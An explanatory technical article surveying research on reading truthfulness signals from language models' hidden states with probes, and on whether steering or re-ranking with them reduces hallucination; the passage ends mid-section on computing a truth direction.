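# Using internal truthfulness signals to steer or re-rank language model outputs, and when this reduces hallucination

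## How a model can encode an answer it does not give

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of what it writes about the world is correct, but some of it is fluent and either false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Since 2022, several research groups have found that these numbers carry information about whether an answer is correct, sometimes even when the model's answer is wrong. Some methods try to reduce hallucination by using this information to alter the hidden states while the model writes, choose among candidate answers, or withhold an answer. How much they reduce it depends on the kind of error and on how one counts hallucinations.

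When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, correctly answers "polar bear". Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked the same question after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, and the model answered "Arctic fox". It had given the correct answer consistently before, because they credited a model with an answer only if it gave that answer six times out of six. Under new prompts, three models failed to give between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers that had passed this test. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the six-answer test showed the model three worked examples and the new prompts showed one.

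An error like "Arctic fox" is a recall failure, meaning that the model can produce the right answer under other conditions. If the model doesn't produce the right answer under any tested condition, the error counts as missing knowledge. A method can recover the right answer only when the error is a recall failure, and when knowledge is missing, the best it can do is get the model to decline to answer.

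Recall failures appear to be common even in strong models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed on between a quarter and a third of them when asked ordinary questions. For instance, a model may complete the statement that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which famous band first played there. Reversing the question caused these failures, while rephrasing it had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the Greenland case, although the two seem to conflict, because the tests compare overall distributions of scores, where answers lost and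 answers gained can cancel, and because Simhi and colleagues changed the text around the question, not the question itself.

Earlier conversation can have the same effect. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that Llama 3.2 3B had answered correctly in two wordings, pressed the model until it accepted a false correction, then asked again. Over 46 such conversations, the model answered correctly 16 times when it could see the whole exchange, and 42 times when it could see only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement before the repeated question. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison showed no difference that remained significant after statistical correction. Dutta and colleagues also warn that such behaviour does not establish that the network represents the fact internally; testing that requires examining the hidden states.

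### From tokens to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). The usual way to picture this goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the vector after layer *l* is

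h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

where a_l comes from the layer's attention part and f_l from its feed-forward part, a small network that works on one token at a time. The vector h_l is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from other tokens to the current one and adds the result to the stream, which is how the last token of a question comes to hold something about the name in the middle of it.

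After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and temperature zero is treated as greedy decoding. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The printed answer therefore contains only the tokens chosen at each step and omits most of what the network computed along the way.

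The answer a model will give, right or wrong, becomes readable in its hidden states well before the output. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models 2,256 questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship, and averaged the hidden states of all questions that received the same answer. Rana then checked how often a new question's state lay nearest the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. All four models showed a one-layer jump, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. But many of the wrong answers were near misses. When given four options, the three models with seven to nine billion parameters chose the right one for 52–60% of the questions they had otherwise answered wrong. The one-billion-parameter model did so for only 6%.

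### Reading a hidden state with a probe

The standard tool for reading hidden states is the probe, or probing classifier, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's representations. The property here is correctness. To build a probe, a researcher collects answers with labels (correct or incorrect), runs each question and answer through the model, and records the hidden state at one layer, often at the last token. A linear probe then computes

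p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones, but doesn't change the language model. The weights w point along a direction in the space of hidden states. A direction along which true and false answers differ on average for a given dataset is called a truth direction. Subtracting the average hidden state of false answers from that of true answers also gives a truth direction, without training a probe.

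In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. They also reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's own answers. This gap is easy to over-read, because judging a given answer is easier than producing one, and random guessing would score 50% on the judging task. A successful probe also does not show that the model's later layers use the information the probe extracts.

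Accuracy depends on the chosen cut-off, so many studies instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right. A probe can also have a high AUROC because it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Within-question AUROC removes that advantage by comparing only answers to the same question.

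### Why the output can depart from the truth

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Representing whether a statement is true helps with this. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) points out that a sentence claiming that the sun orbits the Earth is more likely to be followed by a correction than one claiming that the Earth orbits the sun. A network that represents the first claim as false will predict the next sentence better. But pretraining adjusts the network to predict what people would have written, even when that is false.

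In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood when it has high likelihood under the training text. They asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Among the models of 2021, the largest in each family were generally the least truthful on questions of this kind. Models can also repeat fiction as fact in this way. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. The same model also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), but that error came from not having learned to multiply rather than from imitation.

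Clean data would not remove every error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that the rate at which a pretrained model generates errors is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, occur exactly once in the training data, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of such facts wrong. This part of their argument explains errors caused by missing knowledge.

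Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training then rewards the model for answering anyway. Developers tune the model towards good ratings and test results, and most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Human ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, inherit the raters' preference for confident and fluent answers over hedged ones.

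Writing one token at a time adds another source of error, because the model must continue from the words it has already written. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a model begins a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", where "smallest" is a plausible word choice. GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Random sampling can produce such a start even when a better word had a higher probability.

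### Early work, 2022–2023

In the first studies, researchers asked models to assess their own knowledge. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true, called P(True). P(True) separated right from wrong answers well enough to be useful, and did so better when the model also saw several of its other attempts. It needs only the model's token probabilities, so it is an output baseline that any method based on hidden states has to beat. The researchers also trained an added classifier to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, before the model had proposed one. This ability carried over partly from trivia to arithmetic and code,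 though the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues recognised that such a classifier might be learning how hard a question is for anyone. When they compared two models with different training data, they found a small effect in favour of self-knowledge.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, went inside the network and did without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, writes out each yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and subtracts from each group of hidden states its own average, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer give the pair away. It then fits a probe that assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, minimising

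[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the method from answering 0.5 to everything. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy held (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the contrast rests on a single case. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a more basic problem. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, and the most prominent feature that satisfies it need not be knowledge.

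Azaria and Mitchell returned to labeled data, assembling 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to judge statements from a language model's hidden states, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. Accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for another. Asking the first model directly, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%, as did a classifier trained on the representations of BERT, an older and smaller language model. In the first model's best layer, accuracy ranged from about 61% on animals to 81% on cities. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring every option and choosing the highest. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested the classifier on reworded statements, argues that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance.

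### Where a signal can act

Steering adds a vector to the hidden states as the model generates text; the inference-time intervention of Li and colleagues does this at selected attention heads. A decoding method can compare the scores that different layers give to the next token and favour tokens whose scores rise in the later layers. Re-ranking (also called best-of-N) samples N answers and returns the one with the highest probe score. A system can also abstain or correct a claim when the probe score is low. Re-ranking cannot return an answer that was never sampled, and *Inside-Out* (2025) describes extreme cases in which a model's internal scores identify the right answer perfectly, yet the model is very unlikely to generate it even once.

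### Misconceptions and recall

Experiments on these methods often use four sets of questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote them so that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model they tested in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The other three sets test recall of facts. TriviaQA has about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts. Natural Questions pairs real Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains short factual questions that each have a single correct answer. Its grading distinguishes wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt.

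Avoiding a misconception is a different task from recalling a fact. When someone asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the model mostly has to avoid giving a well-known wrong answer (arthritis). Greater scepticism helps, and so does saying less, since TruthfulQA's truthfulness score counts "I don't know" as truthful. Neither helps the model answer "Oasis" to the question about the Boardwalk club. Questions like that require one name out of thousands, and often there is no popular falsehood to avoid. A truth direction fitted on TruthfulQA may therefore separate popular claims from guarded ones, which would improve answers about knuckles and mirrors without recovering any forgotten names.

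## Checking whether the hidden states hold more than the output

Building a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's hidden states, which providers of closed models generally do not offer. A probe is worth building only if it judges answers better than the best baseline that uses only the model's text and token probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) point out in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that studies of hidden states typically report how well a probe does on its own, and that any baselines they compare it with are often simple. Readers then cannot tell whether the same information was available from the output alone.

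The simplest baseline is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which deals with medical questions, uses three others. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary at one step:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and H is zero when one token has all the probability. The study averages H over up to 20 tokens and treats a high average as a sign of error. Self-consistency draws three answers at temperature 0.7 and counts how many agree with the greedy answer. The last baseline is Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), computed here as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A probe that only matches self-consistency may still be useful because it is faster. It can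 work from a single pass through the model, while self-consistency requires several answers to every question.

The visible features of an answer are another baseline, and can be a strong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), small models wrote the conclusions of logical arguments, and two larger language models graded them. With a four-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognize from the text. Grading by keyword overlap caused a further problem, because those grades depend partly on wording, and any probe that picks up wording will then appear to detect correctness.

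### Behaviour, margin and probe

To remove such clues, Villuri and colleagues reduced the answer to one word. The model receives premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments are built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each appears once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion that differs by a single change of meaning. For example, the true conclusion may be that the application builds and the module has passed its tests, and the false one that the module builds and the application has passed its tests.

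Their audit takes three measurements. Behaviour is the accuracy of the answers the model gives. The margin is the difference between the logits of the two answer words just before the model answers:

m = z_YES − z_NO = (w_YES − w_NO)·h_L

Here h_L is the final hidden state, and w_YES and w_NO are the columns of the output matrix for the two words. If the model must choose between them, greedy decoding gives YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin can therefore rank valid conclusions above invalid ones even when the model gives the same answer to all of them. The third measurement is the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden states, tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

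Suppose behaviour is no better than chance. If the margin still has a high AUROC, the verdict is present in the output but the cut-off at zero is in the wrong place, and moving it will repair the answers without access to hidden states. If the margin's AUROC is near 0.5 but the probe's is high, the verdict is present in the hidden states but missing from the output, and only a method that reads or changes hidden states can recover it. If both are near 0.5, a linear probe finds no verdict, so such a method has nothing to use.

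Qwen3-0.6B, a model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964, but much of this information was also in the output, since the margin m had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. The model always answered YES because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues replaced the cut-off at zero with a number τ, so that the answer is YES only when m exceeds τ. They fitted τ on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure in turn. The fitted value was about 2.93 every time, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0%.

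That is about the best any cut-off on this margin could achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of 1.72, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of 81%. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, so this model did conceal something, but much less than the comparison with its answers suggested.

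Adding four worked examples to the prompt corrected for the offset, as the fitted cut-off did. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. The offset does not seem to come from training on human preferences, since the version of the model without that training also had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

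Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and their order for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed far less. When they reused a cut-off on another wording, accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%, so a developer has to refit the cut-off for each prompt. Arbitrary labels caused a different problem. When the four-billion-parameter model had to write "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that did not, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one ordering. The margin ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and moving the cut-off cannot correct this.

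A conclusion can also sound false on its own. A probe on the small model's hidden states scored 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them. Villuri and colleagues therefore added a second task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant moves a listed number of steps on a grid, and the candidate states where it ends up. Every false position is the true end point of another ant's path, and a probe given only the candidate scored 0.500. The model again answered YES every time.

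| Model and task | Behaviour | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | YES every time | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, paths of 2–3 moves | YES every time | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, paths of 4–6 moves | YES every time | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |

On the longer paths, there was almost nothing to recover from the hidden states. The short paths came closest to showing a verdict hidden from the output. There the probe scored 0.118 higher than the margin, though its score of 0.704 was modest. In the larger models, the probe's advantage on logic shrank to 0.010 and 0.008, but it still gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged. The 8B model's accuracy was lower because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Applying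 a fitted cut-off to its margin gave 94.2% accuracy.

### Knowledge questions and misconceptions

Logic puzzles and grid paths contain no facts to recall, and none of these models has more than eight billion parameters. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) present one of the stronger cases for hidden knowledge on standard benchmarks in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct option from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then compared its accuracy with the model's own. On TruthfulQA, the probe was ahead by 21.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the probe scored 85.8% and the model scored 71.6%. The probe led by only zero to 0.2 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of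 academic knowledge.

The largest gap Park and colleagues found between the probe and the model's choices, 29.3 points, was for Llama on BBQ-Age, a test of stereotypes about age. On about half the questions in BBQ, the passage does not contain enough information and the correct option is "undetermined". On the two parts of BBQ they used, Llama chose this option in only 13–27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38–51%. The probe may be detecting a verdict that does not appear in the output. But we would also expect this difference if Llama's score for "undetermined" were too low by a constant amount, a bias like the small Qwen model's towards YES. Park and colleagues did not compare the probe with option scores corrected for such a bias, so their figures do not separate the two explanations.

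Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, come closer to ruling out a misplaced cut-off. They studied language models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. On the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the scores to cancel any constant preference for the first or second answer. The verdicts of 50 judges still agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on their hidden states agreed 84.6% of the time.

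Answer length explains much of that difference, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, and a probe trained on human labels can learn to do that. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This remaining accuracy is good evidence that these judges' hidden states held information their verdicts did not use. However, the labels record which answer people preferred, not which was true. The probes' advantage also disappeared on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a list of criteria, so there was no second answer that could look more polished.

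Probes do best when a popular falsehood, a stereotype or a polished style pulls the output towards the wrong answer while the hidden states still carry evidence against it. The school science and MMLU questions that Park and colleagues used usually have no such pull, and the probe did hardly better on them than the model's own choices.

A probe that loses to an output baseline may still add something to it. Li, Ma and Wang therefore measured how much AUROC rises when a classifier receives both:

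Δ = AUROC(output + hidden states) − AUROC(output)

Their output-based baseline was much stronger than usual. It combined the chosen answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama. Llama tended to explain its choices, and its gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included the whole explanation. Leaving out the token probabilities and repeated samples increased the gain from hidden states but worsened the combined result, so a large reported gain can reflect a weak baseline.

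In the other task, the models had to produce catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. Hidden states added only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, but the baseline was already close to perfect, so this task is a poor guide to recall in general. For Qwen, a classifier that had only the catalogue numbers reached 0.983, and some of the same numbers could appear in both training and test data. On ordinary questions, though, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) also found that probes trained on one dataset and tested on another gained little over a baseline built from logits.

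### When the output gives weight to an answer the model does not write

A yes-or-no question has a single margin. An open question has thousands of possible answers, and each may have several spellings. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, deal with this by collecting the first tokens of every accepted form of the correct answer and adding up their probabilities at the moment the model begins to answer:

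P_mass = Σ p(v), summed over all first tokens v of the correct answer

Nine Qwen and Llama models each answered 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. All nine had been through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not contain an accepted form of the correct answer, and a hallucination counted as a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the share rose with model size in both families.

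In one of their examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave a total probability of 0.49 to three tokens that begin these names (0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C"). It gave only 0.312 to "Mos", which begins a different answer, but greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos".

P_mass can't be used to choose an answer in practice, because computing it requires a list of correct answers. Yeom and colleagues instead tried adding up the different forms of each answer by grouping the 50 most probable tokens by meaning. Among the errors where the first token was wrong, this recovered 2.4% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 5.7% and 6.7% in the versions without instruction tuning. The cathedral example is typical of small models and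 models without instruction tuning. In large instruction-tuned models, the correct answer usually has nearly all its probability on one token already, and a wrong token has a higher probability. The average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.3 in the untuned models.

The 47% figure is also hard to interpret because, in about four-fifths of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the correct answer and the text went wrong afterwards. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards P_mass, although it may have had nothing to do with the economist. The clearer cases, where the first token was wrong but the correct answer still had substantial probability, made up 3% to 10% of all errors, depending on the model. These cases show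 that some recall failures remain visible in the output probabilities, but they do not provide a score that a system could use without already knowing the answer.

### Whether the model's own states matter

A probe can also predict errors by recognising hard questions, a possibility that Kadavath and colleagues raised in 2022. If that is all it does, the hidden states of another model reading the same question should work equally well. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded hidden states at the last token of each question, before any answer, and trained probes on either a model's own states or those of a different model to predict whether the first model would answer correctly.

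On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states were not reliably better than another model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual ones, so one model's states predicted another's success well. Someone without access to a closed model's hidden states could therefore run an open model on the same questions and, given enough labelled answers from the closed model, train a probe on the open model's states to predict when the closed model is right.

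Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Probes on a model's own states now did better than probes on the other model's states in factual tasks, generally by about 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, but not in mathematics. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it reflects what each model retrieves from memory. However, all the probes did badly on these questions. The reported differences imply that even a model's own states reached an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57, averaged over layers. The selection also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction on these questions.

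Hidden states may be more useful after the model has started writing but before it reaches its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this in a looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Among responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Token probabilities gave 0.515, which is close to chance, and a simple classifier given the prompt and the 48 tokens gave 0.641. Only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, so these figures are uncertain. A language model fine-tuned on the same text did better than the simple classifier, and the paper concludes that across different questions, hidden states do not outperform every method that uses the visible text. However, it reports a signal that distinguishes between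 two answers to the same question, which re-ranking requires.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

Another way to look for knowledge that an answer does not show is to change the prompt. Calderon and colleagues use only a model's output to test whether the model has encoded a fact. They could therefore distinguish missing knowledge from recall failures even in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose hidden states they could not access.

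Models fail to recall encoded facts most often when the facts are obscure. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages tested and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could recall 63.3% from the obscure pages and 84.6% from the popular ones. A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer itself, but not when it could choose from a list.

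When models built for reasoning wrote out intermediate steps, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but no more than 20% of the facts that did not pass the encoding test. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve what they have stored, since these questions require no chain of deductions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts after reasoning.

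Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts that seem accessible only through a model's hidden states may be ones the model can recall in some contexts but not others. They are referring to work such as *Inside-Out*, where Gekhman and colleagues measured an average relative gap of 40% between internal and external knowledge. If Calderon and colleagues are right, a suitable prompt could bring out many of the same facts, so a fair test of a probe should also compare it with outputs produced using other prompts and reasoning.

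The probe could still be useful in that case. The context that worked best in the experiment was the passage leading up to the fact, which someone who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club does not have. Reasoning doesn't require that passage, but it takes extra computation on every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without reasoning. For the strongest models, 10–20% of the facts were accessible only through reasoning. A probe that identified those questions in advance could save most of that computation, even if it didn't contain the answers itself.

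## Building a probe for correct answers

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of answers in its training data, which may not be truth. The choice of training answers therefore matters more than the choice of classifier. A developer can write true and false statements, as Azaria and Mitchell did, or collect the model's own answers and check them. Written statements are easy to produce and their labels are fairly certain, but many of the false ones are claims no model would ever make. Azaria and Mitchell's set includes the claims that zebras fly and that hydrogen has the atomic number 34, because they made most false statements by swapping in a random value.

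Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, measured how much random falsehoods inflate a probe's accuracy. They first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's 83% accuracy with Llama 2-7B. They then replaced the random falsehoods with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth, and accuracy fell to 77%. When they trained and tested the probe on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, it reached only 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

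They made this last test hard on purpose by asking the model each question ten times and keeping only the questions it got right about half the time. Recognising hard questions doesn't help a probe on this test, because the model gave about as many right answers as wrong ones to each question. Part of the drop may instead be because the classifier read only the last token or because GPT-4o mini assigned the labels.

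*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) made a more direct comparison in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A probe trained on written right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.943 on other written answers. The researchers then used the average difference between the written right and wrong answers to rank 817 answers that the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. The direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers was almost at right angles to the direction for written answers. A developer who wants to judge a model's own answers should therefore train the probe on such answers.

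The next step is to mark thousands of answers as right or wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) mostly did this by string matching, counting an answer as correct if an accepted form of the right answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. A manual check showed that this rule rejected correct answers in one dataset, so there they had a language model compare each answer with the reference. They also left out refusals, which are easy to recognise and would have made the task easier.

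### Where to read the hidden state

Orgad and colleagues published this study in October 2024, and later work on probes often follows its design. They let four models with seven or eight billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets covering trivia, film roles, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. They counted every kind of error as a hallucination.

A free-form answer often continues after the words that determine whether it is correct. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, only "Hartford" determines whether the response is right. Orgad and colleagues call these words the exact answer. Earlier probes usually used the last token of the response or the prompt. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last token of the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

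| Score (AUROC on TriviaQA) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, not instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Best output baseline | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The other two models gained only 0.01 or 0.02 from the move. For the Mistral model without instruction tuning, the lowest token probability within the exact answer did as well as the probe. The case for probing was stronger in arithmetic, where Mistral-7B-Instruct's probe rose from 0.74 at the last token to 0.92 at the exact answer, while the best output baseline reached 0.75.

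Finding the exact answer in a response takes an extra step. Orgad and colleagues searched each response for the reference answer and, when that failed, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract the relevant words. A system in use has no reference answer, so it would have to extract the words every time. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, models succeeded in extracting the answer from 95–99% of their own responses. The two-step search also located right and wrong answers in different ways, which could give a probe a small clue unrelated to truth.

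The best layer is usually in the middle of the network or somewhat later. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on written answers, it was between layers 12 and 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer and 0.918 for the last. A developer should choose the layer on training data, because choosing it on the test set inflates the result. Lee and colleagues scored every layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. Averaging the probes from the five best layers gave 0.954, so they didn't need to find the single best layer.

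### Getting a direction from the hidden states

The simplest truth direction is the difference of averages:

δ = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

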